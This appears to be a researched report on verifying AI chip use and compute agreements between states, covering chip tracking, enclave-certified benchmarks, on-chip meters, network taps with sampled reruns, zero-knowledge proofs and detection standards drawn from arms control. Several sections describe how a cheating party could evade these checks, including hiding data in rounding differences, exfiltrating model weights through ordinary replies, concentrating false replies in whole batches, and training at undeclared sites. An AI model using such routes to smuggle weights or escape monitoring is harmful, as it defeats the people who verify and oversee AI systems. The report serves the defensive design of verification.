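Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open source, and can use cryptography to check that a customer's chips are intact. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it estimates the chips' location from server data and communication delays.

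On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is a small share of a world stock equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and the customers using the tool so far are probably not the ones most likely to smuggle. The new requirement is better targeted, since Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, was a cloud provider. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites, which will still be necessary because a missing report does not show where a chip has gone.

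Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export. These might include regular location checks through contact with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

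A later draft allows chips to be tracked through inspections, company declarations or timed signals, of which timed signals are the strictest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this and had put nothing in writing, but its announcement two and a half weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

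The bill was one of three chip-security bills that Congress considered adding to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days.

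One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress passes it, attestation on those chips will mostly help show that they are not in China. It will do little to check Chinese developers' work unless they use the chips in other countries.

### Certifying a test score without revealing the model

An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. It could make private tests like CAISI's easier to trust, and let a Chinese institute test a closed American model without revealing the test questions.

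A Chinese institute and an American developer, for example, would agree on a test program that loads the model, gives it the questions, marks the answers and outputs only the score. Both sides would read the program's code and calculate its fingerprint. The enclave would then start the program, create a new encryption key and send both sides a signed report containing the fingerprint and the key.

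If the report was valid, the developer would encrypt its weights with the key, and the institute would encrypt its questions the same way. Only the enclave could decrypt them. After the test, the enclave would sign a certificate containing the score and a commitment to each file. These commitments are fingerprints that tie the score to the model and questions tested without revealing either.

The score itself reveals very little. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so the result carries about 10 bits of information, while the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 800 billion bits at 8-bit precision. The two sides would still have to make sure the program had no other output, such as a log of the model's answers.

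The certificate would not show that the questions were fair, that the model hadn't memorised the answers or that it had performed as well as it could. It also would not show that the developer had tested the same model it offers the public. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick could have received a valid certificate on LMArena, even though Meta released a different version. To rule out such a switch, the developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves and attach the same model fingerprint to its answers.

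*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a small-scale prototype of this kind of system, which ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues measured how much this protection slows models on Nvidia's H100. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of it came from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip.

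Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips. Ansari's survey found that the protection available on AI chips did not yet cover work shared between several chips. Nvidia advertises protected connections between its newer Blackwell chips, which should make it possible to test larger models. Certifying a training run would be much harder, since it can involve tens of thousands of chips in many servers.

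Some of the cryptography is built into the hardware, so if researchers broke it during a long-lasting agreement, owners would have to replace the chips.

### Chips with flexible built-in guarantees

A measurement identifies the software on a chip, but not how much computing the chip has done. For that, the chip would need a reliable meter. The cheapest option is to use the counters already in the H100, which record operations, memory use and data traffic. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and their readings are accessible through firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

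James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip computed, and would disable part of the chip if the allowance ran out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. This processor could count operations, take fingerprints of the training data and check work against rules that the parties could later update. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

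A guarantee processor could also support a claim that a chip had not done something, by accounting for all the chip's operations. Baker and colleagues propose the same kind of accounting for all of a party's large-scale computing. The verifier would still have to look for chips without a guarantee processor.

Some versions would also enforce the rules. For example, a chip might need a regularly renewed licence and run at 1% of its normal speed if the licence expired. To stop one country from abusing this power, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets a foreign power switch off their computers.

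Ansari found no working prototype of an on-chip meter in the studies reviewed. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started at the beginning of 2027, it would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones may be less secure. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip.

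### Trusting the maker and its government

All these methods require trusting the company that made the chip. If Nvidia kept copies of the secret keys, it could forge reports. It could also issue a certificate for a key that was not in any real chip. A chipmaker could hide a function that leaked data or disabled the chip, and its government could order it to do any of these things. A buyer has little chance of finding such a function among billions of transistors.

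The side that has to trust the maker depends on whose chips are doing the work and who is checking it.

| Chips and place | Side that has to trust the maker | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China, checked by the United States | China | The chips leak secrets or stop working on command |
| Nvidia chips in the United States, checked by China | China | Nvidia helps to forge reports |
| Huawei chips in China, checked by the United States | United States | Huawei helps to forge reports |

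China has publicly raised the fear in the first row. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying, "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

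A year later Beijing also objected to the three chip measures then proposed for the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Both objections serve China's commercial interests, since they encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But the security concern is reasonable even if the H20 has no backdoor, because a location check requires the chip to answer messages from a server abroad, and a buyer can't easily confirm that the check does nothing else.

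There are historical grounds for suspicion too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. The paper suggests such weaknesses might be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences, because that field is less developed than cryptography.

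The verifier has to worry about the chip's owner. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial enclaves. Ansari notes that makers generally do not design these products to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, because they expect the chips to be in a well-run data centre.

The damage an attack could do depends on the claim being checked. A developer that wanted to train a large model secretly would have to compromise thousands of chips, and Ansari considers it implausible that even a state could tamper with that many one by one. But a single compromised chip could be enough to steal a model, as Aarne and Petrie warn, or to sign a false benchmark certificate. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a flaw during design or production, which would affect every chip of that type.

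### Guarded sites, second suppliers and joint designs

One answer to physical attacks is to keep the chips where both sides can watch them. Inspectors could seal the servers, monitor them with cameras, and later open a random sample to look for damage, much as they do under nuclear safeguards. Ansari argues that the protection does not have to be perfect, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

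A guarded site helps against a dishonest owner, but the maker could also be dishonest. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that each bloc make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, with all data passing through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. In their illustration, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. The blocs would still need to trust the case around the processors and the mechanism that compares their outputs. One solution is to nest several cases, each made by a different bloc.

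The countries could also design the security parts together. They could start from open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect, or start from scratch and have each side justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think a joint design would make it much harder to hide a weakness. They think it would be most useful for the physical case, because engineers have better ways of checking software and circuit designs after they are finished.

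A good design is not enough if the factory makes something else, so they also propose joint supervision of production. Representatives of each bloc would be present at the factory, and independent laboratories would take apart about one finished device in 1,000. The chance that at least one of n compromised devices is in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If ten chips are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is only 1%. The chance rises to 63% for 1,000 compromised chips and almost 100% for 36,000, the number needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. Sampling at this rate would be a strong defence against a large secret training run but would offer little protection against someone who needs only a few compromised chips. Even when the sample includes a compromised chip, the laboratory still has to find the flaw.

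All these measures need close cooperation between governments that currently restrict each other's access to chips. Chip makers must cooperate too, which would be easier to arrange while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, but Huawei's production is already outside American control. Other proposals don't require an AI chip that both sides trust, because the verifier repeats part of the work on separate equipment.

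### What is ready to use

Ansari rates each method by how close it is to use. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no basic research, while methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table gives the April 2026 ratings for the methods most relevant here.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Currently deployable |
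| Location by timing, using software alone | Near-term |
| Attestation based on commercial enclaves | Near-term |
| Location checks built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Enclave reports on AI workloads for use in governance | Requires R&D |
| On-chip counting and flexHEGs | Requires R&D |
| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Software-based location checks have advanced since then and are now in use with cooperative customers. An exporter can ask for signed evidence that a chip is genuine and near its stated address, and send an inspector if the evidence is missing. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of export checks that governments could introduce within about a year.

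The prototype suggests that two parties could already certify a small model's benchmark scores if they both trusted the enclave's maker. An American company and an American customer might accept that condition. A Chinese institute would probably want the test run at a guarded site, and would still have to trust that Nvidia had not helped to forge the report.

The methods that would be most useful for an arms-control agreement, such as a trustworthy count of all the operations a chip has performed, are among the least developed. Ansari argues that hardware used to verify a treaty should at least let the other side detect tampering. No AI chip on sale has been shown to do this against a determined state.

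## Recomputing a sample of the declared work

A verifier that does not trust the prover's chips can check some of their work by repeating it on other machines. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original work, so the verifier repeats only a random sample. The prover has to record all its work and hand over commitments to those records before it learns which parts the verifier will pick.

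### Snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of this idea for training. At random moments, each chip's firmware would copy the part of the model held in its memory and store a fingerprint of the copy. The prover would keep the copy and a transcript of the run, consisting of the settings, the training data in order, and the checkpoints (full sets of weights saved along the way). The verifier would receive only fingerprints of the transcript.

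Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each stored fingerprint. To test a transcript, the verifier would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, repeat the training between them and check that

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded later checkpoint, W′ is the recomputed one and ε is a small allowance for rounding. This would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The verifier would learn whether the transcript was valid without seeing the data or the weights.

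A large run leaves traces on so many chips that inspectors need to check only a few. In one of Shavit's examples, a prover owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4% of them for a year to perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming they run at full speed. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in use would have taken at least one in the past month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year have a 90% chance of finding some (1 − 0.962⁶⁰). A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only ten of the chips, and inspectors would need about 24,000 inspections a year to have the same chance of finding it.

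It is harder to show that the transcript describes the run that took place. Shavit suggests making the prover commit to its settings and data order before training, when it cannot know what the snapshots will contain. But this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. Researchers had already fooled simpler schemes of this kind, and Shavit left a provably secure one as an open problem. The proposal also needs special firmware and a cluster that both sides trust, so it faces the same distrust of chipmakers as attestation.

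### Recording traffic at the cables

A more recent design avoids both requirements. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes adding equipment to existing data centres without changing the AI chips. It would divide a data centre into isolated groups of perhaps a few hundred chips. Each group could communicate with the outside only through cables fitted with network taps, devices that copy passing traffic. A check would work as follows:

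1. A user's prompt enters through a tapped cable and the model's reply leaves the same way. The tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic without interpreting it.
2. Only the fingerprints leave the site. The prover keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part of it was.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random. The prover has to produce the matching traffic, the model's weights and a description of the hardware and software it used.
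4. This material goes into a sealed room inside the data centre, which contains computers supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each computer confirms that the traffic matches the fingerprints, runs the model again and checks the result against the agreed rules.
5. If the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

The rules could cover more than the amount of computing. For example, the computers could check that the model was on an approved list or search its replies for signs of a forbidden use. The prover would have to store its customers' conversations for as long as the verifier could ask about them, which Baker and colleagues flag as a confidentiality problem.

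The taps show what goes in and out of a group of chips, but not the calculations inside. Cankaya therefore suggests an optional memory test. The verifier would fill a machine's spare memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it on a short deadline. A machine that could return them in time would have no room left for an undeclared model. Filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours.

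### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust. According to Cankaya, they failed with anything more complex than very simple chips. In this design, the parts that both sides have to trust are therefore not electronic. The most important of these is the optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

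The verifier supplies a tap and trusts the fingerprints it produces. The prover has reason to worry, because the tap handles all its traffic, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover calculates the same fingerprints from its own records and compares them with the copy. Any difference would show that the tap was sending something else. The prover's equipment also receives and retransmits the signal to remove anything hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the fingerprints came through unchanged.

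In the sealed room, each side relies on its own computer. If the verifier's computer finds a violation and the prover's does not, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. This prevents a dishonest prover from producing a clean verdict alone and a dishonest verifier from using the verdict to smuggle secrets out of the room.

Rerunning a large model still takes fast AI chips, and the verifier may not be able to make its own. It can use chips it does not trust if a small, simple device of its own controls them. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, then compares their output with the claimed one. Compromised chips could not simply return the claimed output, because they never receive it.

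### What random checks can catch

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, the chance that 300 checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table covers other cases, and its last column gives the largest share of records that could still be false, at 95% confidence, when the verifier has found no false ones.

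| Checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Share not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

Because the formula does not include the total number of records, a verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million, and the share of records it must check shrinks as data centres grow. The chance of detection also rises over time. If a prover falsified 0.1% of its records, a verifier making 300 checks a day would have a 26% chance of detecting this on the first day and a 99.99% chance over 30 days.

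But even a small share of a large fleet can matter. If each record stands for the same amount of computing, 1% of a fleet of 200,000 H100s is 2,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. After 10,000 clean checks, the share not ruled out would equal 60 chips, which could perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time.

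The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of catching a prover that falsified 1% of its records. Baker and colleagues point out that a check can fall short when a rerun confirms a job's output but the prover has overstated how much computing the job took. The prover could use the overstatement to hide other work.

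*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier reruns declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it needs, then compares the result with the reading from the prover's power meter. No verifier can do this today, and the comparison would be inexact because the two sides' chips and cooling systems differ.

### Deterring a party that has to stay hidden

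A state that joined an agreement and cheated would want to go on looking compliant. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Cankaya gives the condition for deterring it:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the penalty for getting caught were four times what the cheat stood to gain, any chance of detection above 25% should be enough to deter cheating. The cheat also has to avoid detection every time, so a 10% chance of detection each month would leave only a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year. Deterrence would be weaker if the cheat expected a decisive advantage or doubted that the other parties would respond.

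Stored records strengthen deterrence because the verifier can re-examine them later with better software, so anyone who cheats has to evade methods that do not exist yet. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### Errors and false alarms

A check may fail even when nobody has cheated, for example because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory or the checking software has a bug. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such fault as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if the prover could always use faults as an excuse.

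Suppose that one honest record in 10,000 fails its check. At 3,000 checks a day, a compliant prover would produce a false alarm about every three days. A prover that falsified 1% of its records would produce about 30 failures a day, which would be easy to notice. But one that falsified 0.01% would only double the normal failure rate, and that might take weeks to notice. The parties would therefore need to measure the normal rate before the agreement took effect.

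In Cankaya's draft, a prover that cannot produce data matching a fingerprint fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a technical fault, a wrong description of the setup or a false claim, and someone has to investigate. The same applies when the computers in the sealed room disagree. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends by attributing the failure to error or malice. The draft leaves the choice of steps to negotiators. It also calls for a limit on faults, because a dishonest verifier could leak one bit of information with each fault it caused on purpose.

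*Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes between companies that rent out computing, suggests a useful way to find where two calculations diverge. If two parties start from the same state but get different results, they can compare fingerprints halfway through, then halfway through the part still in dispute, and so on, until they find the first step where they differ. For a calculation of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and a referee then has to repeat only that one step.

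### Rounding differences between chips

Even when a developer has declared its work honestly, rerunning that work on AI chips often gives slightly different answers, which would make false alarms common. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines them depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and then the rest of the reply.

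A verifier could accept answers that are close enough, but a dishonest prover could hide information in the permitted differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore tested whether a verifier could reproduce every bit. On unmodified, widely used software, repeated runs matched exactly as long as the chip type, weights, software versions, number of requests and division of work between chips stayed the same. Different cards of the same type gave identical results. The only real randomness came from some software for compressed weights, which added the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

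Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model serves users. The number of requests changes constantly, but the prover can log it at each step. Cankaya then built a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers. It matched all 71 million intermediate values for one part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, at a length of 4,000 tokens. For another part, it matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) provides separate support on a smaller scale, as its simulators exactly reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

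Exact reproduction can also reveal that a prover has named the wrong chip or software, because rounding differences will usually change the last digits of the rerun. This works less well with software designed to give the same answer however many requests it handles, such as DeepSeek's for V4. Such software makes reruns simpler, but the results no longer show how many requests the chip was handling.

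Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical replies a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three high-end server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating a chip's rounding. If 0.1% of replies were false, the chance of detection would be 96%. But the sampled replies in this example come from only 50 batches, each made up of 64 requests that a chip handles together. If the false replies filled whole batches, the chance of sampling one would be about 5%. Sampling replies from 3,200 different batches would avoid this problem, probably with a similar amount of computation, because a reply depends on the number of other requests in its batch but not on their content.

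The tests covered only Nvidia chips. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, and most leading models are of this type. However, Cankaya found that supporting them would need no new kinds of arithmetic.

### Limiting what can leave unexplained

Fingerprints show what left a data centre, but ordinary traffic could still carry hidden information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to reduce this problem. It would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside, overwrite the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, and release packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Each side would commit to a random number, then both would reveal their numbers and the gateway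 would combine them.

The design assumes that guards and sensors have ruled out every other route for data. It would make it harder to get the results of a forbidden calculation out of the building, but it would not stop the calculation itself, and it does not limit hidden information coming in.

The largest remaining gap is in the model's replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how to stop an attacker from smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary replies. In a test on a Qwen model, their replay checks cut the information that replies could secretly carry to below 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to carry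 out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the prover controls all the replies. Exact reruns would push the leak towards zero, so the gateway's value depends heavily on them.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes this leftover information the main thing to measure. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. A token that the calculation predicts with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of unexplained information, which is one bit if q is 50% and about 0.014 bits if q is 99%. The rerun could take place on the prover's machines inside an enclosure controlled by the verifier, or on the verifier's machines inside an enclosure controlled by the prover. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype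 but no measurements.

### Why training is harder to check

A single reply is a small, self-contained piece of work. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 6,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or three to four seconds on an H100 at 35% utilisation. In a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the work between two consecutive checkpoints would take 10²³ FLOP, or about 80,000 GPU-hours, and 300 such checks would repeat 30% of the run.

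Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed for each check, but Shavit notes that one checkpoint may take up terabytes. With 100,000 checkpoints, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the run, but the prover would need 100,000 terabytes to store the checkpoints at one terabyte each.

Training also involves more communication between chips, which constantly exchange large amounts of data, so either the monitored group has to include the whole cluster or the taps have to handle much faster internal links. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which rules out an exact rerun. Other software uses a fixed order, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable. But Cankaya tested exact reproduction only on inference.

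### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. It is a file that lets the verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data behind it. The prover would still have to commit to its records and answer random challenges, but none of the verifier's machines would handle the prover's secrets.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference with a model of 7 billion parameters. The paper's alternative takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies partly on an assumption about how differently models behave. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran another prover on an ordinary processor and reached 57 tokens a minute with a model of only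 0.27 billion parameters.

The cost of proving a calculation has fallen quickly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token calculation by a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proofs with the system take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. A verifier could therefore check a random sample of 3,000 requests for only about $190, and if all the proofs were valid, it could rule out that more than 0.1% of the declared requests were false. Proving one request in 5,000 would increase a prover's computing by about 1%.

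However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights (they are not zero-knowledge), so Solberg recommends the system only for open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters and proves 1,024-token passages at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, though by default each proof checks only one token of the output.

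Both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals, so a developer would have to serve a whole-number version of its model for the proof to cover what users receive. With Sable, that version picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, although its scores on two standard benchmarks were within 1.7 points of the original's for the two models tested. Proving calculations with the exact rounding that real chips use is still an open problem.

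Proofs of training are much further from use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds for each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The newer system produces a proof about a far larger language model in under a minute, but it proves only a single evaluation of the finished model. Proving time therefore doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the proof cannot show how much computing the training used.

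### From separate parts to a working system

Nobody has yet built and tested the whole system. The table separates what exists from what is still missing.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns of inference | Tests on several Nvidia chips | Tests on other makers' chips |
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse's stock exchange | A version that rival states have tried to defeat |
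| Gateway for outgoing traffic | A software simulation running at 39 million bits a second | Hardware for links of 100 billion bits a second |
| Sealed room | Similar systems for simple measurements of nuclear warheads | A version that can rerun AI models |
| Memory test | Early experiments | A test that can tell neighbouring servers apart |
| Checks on training | Methods that repeat parts of a run approximately | A method that is provably hard to fool |

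Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. Similar hardware has already cleaned traffic at the speed of the links in the table. Making the sealed room secure may be harder, because the machines inside handle model weights and customer data, and Cankaya says leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter.

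Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at about $18,000 each, roughly the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, those limits would be $180 million and $18 million. These figures are targets, not cost estimates. The draft also aims for installation within weeks or months, so it avoids new chips.

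All of this depends on physical guarding. The taps are useful only if every signal passes through them, so guards and sensors would have to monitor who enters the building, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers emit unusual radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would also remove randomly chosen splitters and other parts for examination. Cankaya does not expect seals and tamper-resistant cases to replace guards in the near future. Guarding declared sites cannot detect chips at undeclared ones, and stricter monitoring gives a cheat more to gain by moving work there.

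## How much certainty a safety agreement would need

No verification system catches every violation, so the parties to an agreement have to decide which violations they must catch and how quickly. Governments faced the same question over missiles and nuclear material, and their answers are a useful starting point for AI.

### Standards from arms control

In 1979 the Carter administration argued that the United States could "adequately" verify SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles and bombers. It meant that American intelligence would notice any cheating serious enough to affect the military balance, in time for the country to respond. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which sounded stricter but was much the same test. Its arms-control adviser Paul Nitze explained in 1988 that the term meant the United States should detect any militarily significant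 violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit. Under both standards, a treaty can be worth signing even if small violations go unnoticed.

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, within a set time and with a set probability. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kg. The time is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, because the owner would first have to extract it. In planning inspections, the IAEA has treated a 90% chance of detection as high and a 20% chance as low.

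### An amount, a time and a probability for AI

For AI, the obvious unit is FLOP. The 8 kg figure comes from the physics of bombs, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit may not address the danger that led states to agree on it.

The time is harder to meet than it is for plutonium. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive, so other states could never be sure that the owner had deleted every copy. Inspectors can put recovered plutonium back under seal, but they cannot do anything similar with a finished model. The verifier therefore has to notice a forbidden training run before it ends:

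time to detect = length of the run − time needed to stop it

If a run takes 11 months and the other parties need three months to stop it, the verifier has eight months to detect it. If the verifier has a chance q of noticing the run each month, its chance of noticing it within eight months is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A monthly chance of 25% is enough to reach the IAEA's 90%. If the run takes only a month, no monthly inspection would leave time to stop it, and the verifier would have to find the cluster before training began.

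The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheater could gain and lose, so it may be lower for a company that relies on foreign chips than for a government seeking a military advantage.

### Four kinds of agreement

The table lists four kinds of agreement, from least to most demanding. Completeness matters more with each step, because the verifier has to rule out more undeclared activities.

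| Agreement | Claims to check | What a declaration must cover in full | Useful evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Warnings and test methods are genuine | Nothing | Incident reports, public sources | Feasible now |
| Rules triggered by a tested capability | The developer tested the right model, and the test was good enough | All highly capable models, including unreleased ones | Reruns, certified scores, inside access | Now for released weights; a few years for closed models; no date for tests that can rule out a capability |
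| Cap on training compute | No training run exceeded the cap | All large clusters | Chip counts, satellite images, recomputation, inspectors | A few years for known data centres; no date for small hidden clusters |
| Halt | No forbidden training or research took place | All clusters and all relevant research | The same, plus whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now for chips that are switched off; a few years for chips that keep running; no date for small experiments |

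### Exchanging information

The United States and China have started with the least demanding kind of agreement. In May 2026 they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

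Exchanges of safety knowledge need little verification. A government that receives a test method can try it on its own country's models. If it receives a warning about a flaw, it can look for the flaw itself. But a government's silence doesn't prove that it has had no incidents, since it might prefer to keep an embarrassing one secret. Harack and colleagues think agreements to share knowledge can be verified today, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse what it learns.

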